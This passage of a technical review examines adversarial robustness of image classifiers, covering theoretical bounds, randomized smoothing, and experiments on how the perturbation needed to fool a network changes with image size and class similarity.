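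A related group of results starts from a classifier's ordinary mistakes. If a classifier gets a small share of inputs wrong and the data distribution is concentrated enough, almost every correctly classified image lies near one of those errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) separates these results from ones that hold even for a classifier with no test error. The argument would apply more strongly to bird classifiers than to CIFAR-10 classifiers because they make more mistakes. It still requires an assumption about how widely the data are spread, which can be checked.

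### How much of the cube a class fills

The relevant condition comes from Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. A class is localised at rate a if some set S contains nearly all of its probability while

$$\text{Vol}(S) \le C\,e^{-a n}$$

for a constant C. (They use the word "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.)

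Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that its images are concentrated in a small fraction of the input space's volume. When the classes are equally common, all of them must be localised. If a classifier withstands every ℓ2 change up to a on nearly all images of a class, those images must lie at least a distance a from the boundary of the region it assigns to that class. Removing a layer of thickness a from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume, so the robustly classified images must fit into the little that remains. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% leaves about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume.

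But localisation is not sufficient, because two classes could be concentrated in the same tiny set, and no classifier could then tell them apart even without an attack. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition that few images of any class may lie within distance 2a of the sets where the other classes are concentrated. Under this stronger condition, a robust classifier exists, and it assigns to each class everything within distance a of that class's set. The proof does not give a practical way to learn those sets from photographs. For two sparrow species, separation is more doubtful than localisation, since the images of each species may occupy a tiny part of the cube and still lie right beside those of the other.

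Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation on three datasets. Besides Food-30, they used VegSeed, with photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and ResynthDB, in which the classes are ten AI image generators. For each class they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the principal components (the directions in which the images vary most, next most, and so on). The decay rate is

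$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \text{Vol(box)}}{n},$$

so e^(−λ) is the typical side length of the box, where the whole cube has side 1.

| Average λ over classes | 32 pixels | 48 pixels | 64 pixels | 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the typical side falls from 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96. The rate of decay therefore rises with n, and the volume shrinks faster than exponentially.

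This makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues uninformative for perturbations of practical size. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λn) has U of at least e^(λn), so the bound can only become informative once π·MSE exceeds roughly λ. For VegSeed, that requires an MSE of about 0.25 at 32 pixels and about 0.93 at 96 pixels. Replacing any photograph with a uniform mid-grey gives an MSE of at most 0.25, so even at 32 pixels the theorem can guarantee an adversarial example only when the attacker is allowed to erase the picture. The attacks that succeed in practice need an MSE of around 10⁻⁴ or less.

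The estimates of λ are rough. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless it is fitted to more than n images, and a 96×96-pixel image has 27,648 values. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. New photographs would probably widen the box and lower λ, suggesting that the current estimates are too high. However, the box also includes a lot of empty space because it has to contain every image, and this biases the estimates downward.

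Part of the rise in λ with image size may also be an artefact of having too few images. The dataset has about ten images per dimension at 32 pixels but barely more than one at 96, and a box fitted to so few points comes out too thin. For independent Gaussian data, this would inflate λ by about 0.03 at 32 pixels and 0.4 at 96. The measured rise for VegSeed is much larger, at 2.1, but the true error could also be larger because edited copies of 300 photographs are far from independent. The bound would remain uninformative even if λ were a hundred times smaller.

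However, an empty bound is not evidence of robustness, and on the same three datasets, attacks needed a smaller MSE as the images grew. λ also does not translate into a perturbation that some classifier could withstand, because Pal and colleagues work with data in a ball of radius 1, not in the cube. The separation condition remains untested, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check for real images.

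They did fit a box to each dataset as a whole, which gives a faint hint about whether the class boxes overlap. At 96 pixels, λ for a VegSeed class exceeds λ for all of VegSeed by 0.60. For ResynthDB the difference is only 0.24. The ten generators received the same text prompts, so their images share much of their content, and it makes sense that one generator's box would be nearly as large as the box for all ten. But the relative size of boxes doesn't determine whether they overlap.

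### Forcing a particular wrong label

An attacker may want a particular wrong answer. With 200 species, the region for that answer might fill only 1/200 of the cube, but the argument above expands a set that fills at least half of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the argument to smaller regions by expanding them in two stages.

Let V be a lower limit on the volume of every class's region. First expand the target region by

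$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi}} .$$

The expanded region now fills at least half the cube. (If it did not, everything outside it would fill more than half, and expanding that by ε₀ would have to cover part of the target itself, which is more than ε₀ away.) From there the untargeted argument applies as before. The total distance is ε + ε₀, so the MSE rises by a factor of

$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V)}{\pi\, n\cdot \text{MSE}}}\right)^{2}.$$

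With V = 1/200, ε₀ is about 1.3 at every image size. At an MSE of 10⁻⁴, ε is 1.1 for a 64-pixel image and 3.9 for a 224-pixel image, so the factor falls from about 4.7 to 1.8. It tends to 1 as the image grows. The number of classes matters little, because V enters through a logarithm: with ten equal regions instead of 200, the factor at 224 pixels would be 1.5. (The final bound in the paper has an extra 2 in front of the root, which would give 11.2 and 2.8, but the derivation does not need it.)

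Like the untargeted theorem, this one assumes that U is bounded, but the same paper's measurements of λ show that this assumption fails on its own data. The guaranteed probability of success, 1 − U·e^(−πn·MSE), is therefore as uninformative for real photographs as the untargeted bound. The regions of 200 classes average 1/200 of the cube, but some could be far smaller, so the assumption about V may also fail.

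Their experiments match the direction the theorem predicts, but not its numbers. On Food-30, targeted attacks, which force a chosen label, needed 3.6 times the MSE of untargeted attacks at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400, averaged over target classes. With V = 1/30 and the measured untargeted MSE, the formula gives ratios of 2.3 and 1.4. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell at first and then rose to 3.9 at 400 pixels, where the perturbations were so small that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical error. In these experiments, targeted attacks needed only a few times the MSE of untargeted ones, but the theorem does not explain this result.

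### Directions the training images never use

Localisation also suggests a different explanation. If photographs occupy a thin sheet in a huge space, ordinary training never tests the network away from that sheet. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) builds a theory on this idea. It distinguishes the ambient dimension n, which is the dimension of the whole space, from the intrinsic dimension d, which is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary while remaining a plausible member of the dataset. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072, while estimates of d from three standard methods fall between 9 and 32.

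In one model, the data form clusters, each with one of two labels. Each image is the sum of a d-dimensional signal embedded in n-dimensional space, a random offset shared by its cluster, and a little noise. A two-layer ReLU network trains on these images until it converges. Each first-layer weight vector then has one part along the signal's directions and another perpendicular to them. The cluster offsets affect the perpendicular part, but the signal does not. On ordinary images, this part acts like an extra constant, but an attacker can exploit it by moving an image in the perpendicular directions.

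The network still classifies new images from the clusters correctly with high probability, so its test accuracy gives no warning. Haldar and colleagues prove upper limits on the change that suffices to flip the label. Write τ² for the variance of the offset per input value, and hold the number of clusters and the balance of labels fixed. In the unused directions, the limits scale as

$$\text{ℓ2: } \frac{d}{\tau\sqrt{n-d}}, \qquad\qquad \text{ℓ∞: } \frac{d\sqrt{\log (n-d)}}{\tau\,(n-d)} .$$

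The theory requires τ² to shrink at least as fast as d/n. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, the ℓ2 limit levels off as n grows, while the ℓ∞ limit falls towards zero at nearly 1/√n. Apart from the logarithm, these rates match those from the gradient argument, although that argument was about untrained networks.

This result requires the offsets. In an earlier model by Melamed and colleagues, the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, with no offsets. Haldar and colleagues show that the unused part of the weights would then vanish at convergence. If training stopped early, only a remnant of the starting weights would be left in that part.

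A test of the theory added grey borders of increasing width around MNIST digits. A border adds input values but no information, and it leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. Fooling a network that ignored the border would take exactly the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes as before. For the trained networks, however, the ℓ2 change needed fell as the border widened and then levelled off, as the theory predicts, and robustness to ℓ∞ attacks fell too. Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, gave the same ℓ∞ pattern. However, one layer grew with the padded image, so the networks for wider borders also had more weights.

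Borders are an artificial way to enlarge an image, so Haldar and colleagues also used ImageNet's dog and church photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels. They trained an 18-layer residual network for 20 epochs at each size and averaged the results over 30 runs. The networks reached about 99% accuracy at every size, but their robust accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD attacks of up to 16/255 fell as resolution rose. Between 64 and 320 pixels, n grew 25-fold, while the highest of the three estimates of d rose only from 28.9 to 31.3.

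Telling a dog from a church is very different from fine-grained classification. 64 pixels are plenty for it, so extra resolution is of almost no use. With aircraft, extra resolution can reveal the windows that distinguish one 737 from another. Such a detail would barely affect an estimate of d for a whole dataset, so a constant d does not show that the added pixels are useless to a fine-grained classifier.

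Haldar and colleagues expect adversarial training to help because it adds examples around every training image in all n directions. Adversarial training would also need many more images to cover the full n-dimensional space. The expected benefit fits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that strong adversarial training removed the effect of repeated pixels. However, the effect persisted in the adversarially trained Food-30 network, which had 400 training photographs per class.

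### Noise and image size

Randomized smoothing points the other way. Cohen and colleagues, who proved its standard ℓ2 guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, observed that larger images tolerate more noise before their content is lost. If a share p of an image's noisy copies receives the winning label, that label provably cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

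where σ is the noise level per value and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The image size does not appear, so a larger image gains only by tolerating a larger σ. Pal and colleagues cite guarantees of this kind on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as a reason to doubt that adversarial examples are unavoidable on natural images.

The advantage disappears for ℓ∞ changes. Covering every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 for 32×32 images and 12.17 for 224×224 images. Even if 99% of the noisy copies received the right label, the noise's standard deviation σ would have to be 0.75 at the lower resolution and 5.2 at the higher one, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* proves that any noise distribution has this problem if it guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every underlying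 classifier. The typical size of the noise on almost every pixel must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of pixels. Because pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually becomes much larger than the differences between them as resolution increases.

The two results are compatible. Averaging 7×7 blocks reduces noise of 5.2 to 0.75, which makes the large image exactly as robust in ℓ∞ as the small one. However, only the coarse content of the picture survives the averaging. A classifier that relies on fine detail, such as the markings that distinguish two sparrows, loses that detail to the noise well before the outline of the bird disappears.

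## Experiments that vary only the image size

Some of the evidence for the theories comes from images enlarged artificially, by copying pixels or adding borders. A more direct test shrinks large photographs to several sizes and trains a separate network at each size. Haldar and colleagues did this in their dog-versus-church test, as did Simon-Gabriel and colleagues in one experiment, and in both, vulnerability grew with image size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the same kind of test with more datasets, architectures and defences.

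### Three datasets at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used three datasets with large original images: VegSeed (4,500 seed photographs at 3,456×4,608 pixels), Food-30 (15,000 photographs at 512×512) and ResynthDB (17,411 AI-generated images at 1,024×1,024). They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. They kept the same split into training, validation and test images at every size.

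The experiments used four architectures. MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks that started from ImageNet weights. The fourth is the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text. This encoder stayed frozen, and only a small new classifier on top of it was trained. For each architecture, the experiments compared ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of every input, and a neural denoiser applied to every input. With three datasets and four image sizes, this makes 192 networks, each using images of only one size.

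Their attack is a version of PGD designed to find the smallest successful change. It takes small ℓ2 steps that raise the loss and stops as soon as the label changes, or after 5,000 steps. They tuned the step size to keep the change small. A path that follows the gradient is rarely the shortest one, so the results are upper bounds on the smallest change. The table gives the MSE at which the attack reaches 90% success against the most robust network at each image size.

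| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold |

The same trend appears at other success rates and in the less robust networks. On Food-30, all 16 combinations of architecture and defence lost robustness at every increase in size, by a total factor of between 4.9 and 28. On ResynthDB, all 16 were less robust at 400 pixels than at 64, and 14 lost robustness at every increase.

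Only one network was trained per combination, so the variation between training runs is unknown. VegSeed has only 450 test images, which leaves about 45 beyond the 90% mark. Still, 32 networks are unlikely to shift in the same direction by chance.

### Following one architecture

On two of the datasets, the most robust network at 64 pixels is not the most robust at 400. For VegSeed, the most robust network is an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 64 pixels and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the other sizes. For ResynthDB, it is an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256, and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. For these two datasets, the drops in the table therefore reflect a change of network as well as a change of size. The next table keeps the network fixed and adds the ℓ2 change, calculated from the MSE.

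| Dataset | Adversarially trained network | Fall in MSE, 64 to 400 pixels | ℓ2 change at 64 | ℓ2 change at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | ResNet-50 | 5.6-fold | 1.72 | 4.55 |
| Food-30 | ResNet-50 | 5.6-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB | EfficientNet | 23-fold | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| ResynthDB | ResNet-50 | 235-fold | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| ResynthDB | MobileNet | 342-fold | 0.93 | 0.32 |

The 15-fold fall on VegSeed shrinks to 5.6-fold, the same as on Food-30. EfficientNet was unusually robust at 64 pixels, but its robustness fell at least 6.7-fold between 64 and 128 pixels, compared with only 2.4-fold for ResNet-50. On ResynthDB the selection has the opposite effect, because it hides how poorly two of the networks performed.

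A 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one, so a 39-fold fall in MSE leaves the ℓ2 change the same. MSE fell by much less than that for the VegSeed network, so the conclusion about robustness depends on the unit, as it does on Food-30. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet on ResynthDB, MSE fell by much more, and the ℓ2 change at 400 pixels was less than half that at 64 pixels, so the conclusion is the same in either unit.

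Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger where classification relies on weaker cues. That seems plausible for ResynthDB, because the traces that distinguish one generator from another probably lie in fine texture, which shrinking blurs. A network trained at 64 pixels would then have to use coarser cues, while one trained at 400 could use faint traces that an equally faint change can erase. If so, the experiment changed the cues available to the network as well as the number of pixels.

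The attacks behind the smallest ResynthDB figures would also be hard to carry out. Rounding an image to 256 brightness levels introduces an MSE of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, and 13 of the 16 networks at 400 pixels failed at a lower MSE than that. Saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round away much of the change. An attacker who had to deliver a file would therefore need a larger change, so robustness may fall less in practice than it did in the measurements.

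### Training that may weaken with size

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used an unusual form of adversarial training. Their training attack also stops at the first error, so they trained on a mixture of clean images and images that only just fooled the network. The attack's nominal ℓ2 budget was 1,000, but two 400×400-pixel images can be at most 693 apart, so the budget never limited the attack.

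The number of steps may have limited the training attack, though. It took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step has a fixed ℓ2 length, as is usual in ℓ2 PGD, the attack could change an image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 2.0, whatever the image size. Spread evenly over all pixel values, that is 4.6 brightness levels per value at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400. The networks for larger images would then have trained against a much weaker attack per value, which could itself lower the MSE needed to fool them.

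The Food-30 results are evidence against this being the main cause. The MSE an attack needed against the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 still fell 7.9-fold as the images grew, although that model was trained without the attack. Adversarial training raised the MSE needed 23-fold at 64 pixels and 33-fold at 400, so it helped at least as much on the larger images. On ResynthDB, however, it helped less as the images grew, raising the MSE needed against ResNet-50 by a factor of 7.4 at 64 pixels and 4.2 at 400.

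Changing the image size changes other things too, even under ordinary training. ResNet-50 halves the width of its internal maps five times, which turns a 64-pixel image into a 2×2 map and a 400-pixel image into a 13×13 one. Each unit covers a smaller part of the photograph when the image is large. The ImageNet weights come from training at one scale, commonly 224 pixels, and fine-tuning has to adapt them to objects that look much smaller or larger. VegSeed has only 240 training photographs per class for this fine-tuning.

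JPEG compression may also cause gradient masking, because it rounds numbers and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The CLIP network that ranks first on ResynthDB at 400 pixels uses JPEG compression, so it may have this problem.

### What the CLIP networks can isolate

CLIP's encoder takes 224×224 images, so the pipeline enlarges the 64- and 128-pixel images and shrinks the 256- and 400-pixel ones. The encoder receives 150,528 values whatever the original image size. Its weights never change, so adversarial training can adjust only the small classifier on top, which may be why it helped CLIP so little on Food-30.

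CLIP's encoder is fixed, so a fall in CLIP's figures cannot come from a network with more inputs or different starting weights. On Food-30, the figures still fell by a factor of 4.9 to 6.5. The cause depends on whether the attacker changes the image before or after the resize, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not specify.

If the attack is applied after the resize, the attacker controls the same 150,528 values at every nominal size, and the images differ only in how much detail they contain. The CLIP results would then show an effect of detail, not of input dimension.

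If the attack is applied before the image is enlarged, an attacker with a 64-pixel image controls 12,288 values, and the enlargement spreads each of them smoothly over the encoder's input. With a 256-pixel image, the attacker can also use fine patterns. The CLIP results would then reflect both the range of changes the attacker can make and the amount of detail in the image.

Neither interpretation easily explains the last step, from 256 to 400 pixels. Photographs of either size look almost the same once they are shrunk to 224, yet the MSE fell by a further factor of 1.5 to 1.8 on Food-30 and 2.1 to 2.8 on ResynthDB. The resizing filter is one possible explanation, because a simple bilinear filter can give some pixels much more weight than others when it shrinks an image by nearly half. An attacker who alters the image before it is resized could lower the MSE by concentrating the changes on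 the heavily weighted pixels.

Another experiment varied how many pixels the attacker could change while keeping the picture's content the same. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) used a vision transformer to flag images from outside a familiar dataset. The transformer took CIFAR images enlarged from 32 to 384 pixels. In one version the attacker changed the enlarged image directly, and in the other the attacker changed the 32-pixel image and computed gradients through the enlargement. At a given attack strength, the detector was harder to attack through the 32-pixel image.

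The direction of this result follows from the ℓ∞ budget. Interpolating pixel changes never produces a change larger than the largest original one, so an attacker at 384 pixels can reproduce any attack made at 32 pixels. Only the size of the gap had to be measured, and the test used just 32 attacked images.

*How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) varied the attacker's freedom without resizing images, by restricting the change to a subspace of the input. The subspace's dimension and the budget ε trade off predictably, so an attacker with fewer dimensions can reach the same success rate with a larger ε. Some of the harm from larger images could therefore come from the extra directions available to the attacker, but those directions help only if the network responds to fine patterns.

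### Forcing a chosen label at each size

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues repeated the experiment with targeted attacks on the most robust networks. For each target class, they excluded images that belonged to that class or that the network already assigned to it. The MSE needed for 90% success, averaged over target classes, fell 26-fold on VegSeed between 64 and 400 pixels, 7.5-fold on Food-30 and 19-fold on ResynthDB.

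The table shows how many times the untargeted MSE an attacker needed in order to force a chosen label.

| Dataset | Target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | average | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| VegSeed | hardest | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Food-30 | average | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Food-30 | hardest | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| ResynthDB | average | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
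| ResynthDB | hardest | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

The ratio of targeted to untargeted perturbation size mostly declines up to 256 pixels and then levels off or rises, except for the Food-30 average. The results do not show the steady decline towards 1 that the targeted theorem predicts. The experiments used a fixed step size for the targeted attacks but a tuned one for the untargeted attacks, which could inflate these ratios somewhat. The choice of target has a limited effect, since the hardest class needed at most 1.9 times the average MSE. In a comparison of every pair of original and target classes, an attacker could in practice reach every target.

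### Halving and doubling small images

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested five datasets at three image sizes each. They trained every network on clean images. They used ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Their attacks were FGSM, PGD, BIM (which repeats FGSM in small steps) and DeepFool, which moves the image towards the nearest class boundary of a linear approximation to the network. They also tried two defences that smooth the input before classification, JPEG compression and total variation minimisation (TVM).

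Pan and Zufelt compared MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images that were 14, 28 and 56 pixels wide. Without a defence, the 14-pixel images were the most robust to every attack, with one exception. Pan and Zufelt suggest that small images force the network to learn more general features, or give the attacker fewer pixels to change. The smaller number of pixels cannot be the whole explanation, since a network given 56-pixel images could shrink them first.

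Compression often reversed the order at small budgets, where larger images generally kept more accuracy because smoothing removed the attack and left enough of the picture to classify. On 14-pixel images, TVM at budgets up to 8/255 reduced accuracy more than the attacks it was meant to stop. At 16/255, the small images often did better again, and accuracy at 56 pixels collapsed under several attacks.

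Without a defence, CIFAR-100 images did better at their original 32 pixels than at 16 or 64. With TVM and a small attack budget, 32-pixel images beat 16-pixel images by 14 percentage points and 64-pixel images by 2 to 5. With JPEG compression, the largest images again did best at small budgets and lost accuracy fastest as the budget grew. Pan and Zufelt call 32 pixels a "sweet spot", large enough to learn from and small enough to limit the attacker.

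A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that researchers designed the network layout and its training settings for 32-pixel images. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Zufelt's network reached 94.8% clean accuracy at 32 pixels, but they could not get past 65% at the other two sizes without starting from the 32-pixel weights. A 64-pixel copy of a CIFAR image contains everything the original did, so the low accuracy at that size is a training problem. They also report accuracy under attack, so the 16-pixel networks could have had a lower attack success rate and still scored lower on that measure.

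The ImageNet results cover image sizes of 56, 112 and 224 pixels. Without a defence, every attack cut accuracy to between 0 and 3.1%, and Pan and Zufelt rightly do not rank the sizes. With TVM, the 224-pixel network had the highest accuracy at every perturbation budget, though its accuracy also fell most steeply. With JPEG compression, the same network did very poorly at 8/255 and 16/255.

These results probably overstate the gains from compression. Against DeepFool, accuracy with either defence barely depended on the budget, and on 56-pixel digits it stayed above 97% even at 16/255. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so almost any smoothing can move the image back across it. This suggests that the attacks did not take compression into account. An attacker who accounted for compression could look for a coarser change that survives it.

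Larger images can help a detector in a similar way. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) tested attacks on CelebA-HQ faces and ImageNet images at 32, 64 and 128 pixels, and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and evaded a detector. The detector caught FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack more reliably as the images grew. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for small changes, succeeded about as often at every size. The likely reason is that an attack that changes nearly every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ budget leaves more evidence in a larger image. The extra evidence helps the detector but doesn't make the classifier itself harder to fool.

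### Robust ImageNet networks tested on larger images

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) provides the clearest evidence in favour of larger images. Singh and colleagues trained networks adversarially on 224-pixel images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels without retraining. All eight networks were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, where robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points higher than at 224. The researchers found this surprising because an attacker with the same ℓ∞ budget can change more pixels in a larger image.

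For their largest convolutional network, they report accuracy at several budgets. The attack success rates below are calculated from those figures.

| | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Robust accuracy, 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| Attack success rate, 4/255 | 28.5% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
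| Robust accuracy, 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |
| Attack success rate, 8/255 | 60.2% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 61.6% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from higher clean accuracy. From 224 to 288 pixels, robust accuracy at 4/255 rises by 1.1 points even though the attack success rate also rises slightly. The network classifies more clean photographs correctly, and the attack causes it to misclassify about the same share of them. At 8/255, the attacker's advantage grows faster, and robust accuracy at 288 and 320 pixels drops below its level at 224. Singh and colleagues also attribute the diminishing returns to attack strength overtaking the improvement in clean accuracy.

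The improvement in clean accuracy has little to do with adversarial training. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) found that an ordinary ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels was most accurate when tested at 288. Random cropping during training tends to magnify objects, so a larger test image probably brings them closer to their size in training. If so, a network trained at 288 pixels might well do best at a still larger size.

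Singh and colleagues also tested ℓ2 attacks, raising the budget in proportion to the image's side length so that the change per value stayed the same. The gains from larger images were then marginal.

### Why the studies disagree

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ask how much change an attacker needs, and count only images that the network classified correctly at first. Singh and colleagues ask how many test images survive a fixed attack. Both can be right about the same network. Since robust accuracy is clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), it rises with image size whenever

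$$\frac{\text{clean accuracy, large}}{\text{clean accuracy, small}} \;>\; \frac{1-\text{ASR, small}}{1-\text{ASR, large}} .$$

In the table above, the left side is 1.024 for the step from 224 to 288 pixels. At 4/255, the right side is 1.004, so the larger image is more robust. At 8/255, the right side rises to 1.044, and the larger image is less robust.

With no attack, both attack success rates are zero, so the network with the higher clean accuracy has the higher overall accuracy, and it keeps that lead when the budget is small enough. A larger image can therefore be better at 2/255 and worse at 16/255, as several of Pan and Zufelt's compression results suggest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also observe in their curves that networks with larger inputs may have higher overall accuracy at very small distortions but lower accuracy at larger ones.

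The range of sizes matters too. Going from 224 to 288 pixels multiplies √n by only 1.29, so even the full √n effect would be modest, whereas going from 64 to 400 multiplies it by 6.25. Singh and colleagues' networks had also trained against a proper ℓ∞ budget, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found can weaken the effect of size. Singh and colleagues' result therefore does not contradict the fall measured on Food-30.

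The effect of image size also depends on whether the extra pixels contain useful detail. Enlarging a CIFAR image or a digit adds no information, so it may reduce robustness but should not raise clean accuracy. Shrinking a large photograph removes real detail, so the larger version can have higher clean accuracy, which can offset some or all of the accuracy it loses under attack. This gain should be greatest when the classes differ only in small details. A bird classifier could therefore have higher robust accuracy on larger images when the perturbation budget is small, even if each correctly classified photograph takes a smaller change per pixel value to fool.

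An experiment to separate these effects would adversarially train networks on the same fine-grained photographs at several image sizes, with the same ℓ∞ budget at every size. It would report clean accuracy and the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The baseline should be a network that first downsamples the large photographs by averaging pixels.

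## How similar classes affect the distance to an error

Two sparrow species look more alike than a frog and a truck at any image size. With some classifiers, an attacker needs a smaller change to get one sparrow species mistaken for the other than to get a frog mistaken for a truck. Similarity alone doesn't guarantee this, and in one experiment on trained networks, class similarity mattered less than one might expect.

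### The distance to a boundary

A linear classifier gives each class i a score, sᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of n weights and bᵢ is a constant. It returns the class with the highest score. Suppose it labels an image x of class i correctly. Adding δ to the image changes the lead of class i over class j by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·δ, and the label can switch to j once the lead is gone. The smallest change that removes the lead has size

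$$d_{ij}(x)=\frac{s_i(x)-s_j(x)}{\|w_i-w_j\|_*}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the attack. It equals the most that a change of size 1 can reduce the lead. For an ℓ∞ attack the dual is the ℓ1 norm, and for an ℓ2 attack it is the ℓ2 norm. The distance to an error is the smallest dᵢⱼ over all wrong classes. In a neural network, the gradients of the scores replace the weights, and the formula becomes an approximation for small changes.

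Similar classes tend to get similar scores, which makes the numerator small, but they also tend to have similar weights, which makes the denominator small too. Suppose that for an image of a sparrow, the correct class scores 4 higher than "truck", with a weight difference of norm 8, and 1 higher than another sparrow class, with a weight difference of norm 1. The distance to "truck" is 0.5 and the distance to the other sparrow is 1, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the prediction to "truck", even though the other sparrow has the second-highest score.

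The distance to an error does shrink as classes become more similar if the classifier picks the class whose average image is nearest in ℓ2. This rule is linear, so the distance to the boundary between classes i and j is the lead in score divided by the norm of the weight difference. For an image at the average of class i, the lead is half the squared distance between the two averages and the norm is that distance, so the boundary lies halfway between the averages. If the distance between the averages halves, the lead falls to a quarter and the norm to half, so the distance to an error also halves.

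Pushing the features of different species apart, as Nakka and Salzmann did for birds, does not necessarily help. It increases the lead, but the gradients in the same formula may grow by the same factor.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that the sensitivity a network needs to tell classes apart also makes it easier to attack. Wang replaced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network with a rule that picks the class whose centre is nearest in feature space. Without adversarial training, the new network kept high accuracy under a small ℓ∞ attack that made the ordinary network's accuracy collapse. Wang's explanation is that a change in the features alters an ordinary score by a larger proportion than it alters a distance. However, the label depends on the difference between two scores, not on the proportional change in one. The nearest-centre rule is also linear in the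 features, so the formula above applies to both networks. The difference in accuracy must then come from the features and centres that training produced, or from the attack working less well on distances.

### Two images less than 2ε apart

If two images of different classes lie less than 2ε apart, no classifier can be robust on both. Their midpoint is less than ε from each, so an attacker can turn either image into it. The classifier gives the midpoint only one label, which is wrong for at least one of the two images.

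Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if images of different classes always lie at least 2r apart, a classifier can withstand every change smaller than r. It can do so by returning the class of the nearest possible image, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other.

They then measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The last column below shows half the smallest such distance between training images, which is the largest budget that the training images allow.

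| Dataset | Attack budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest possible ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
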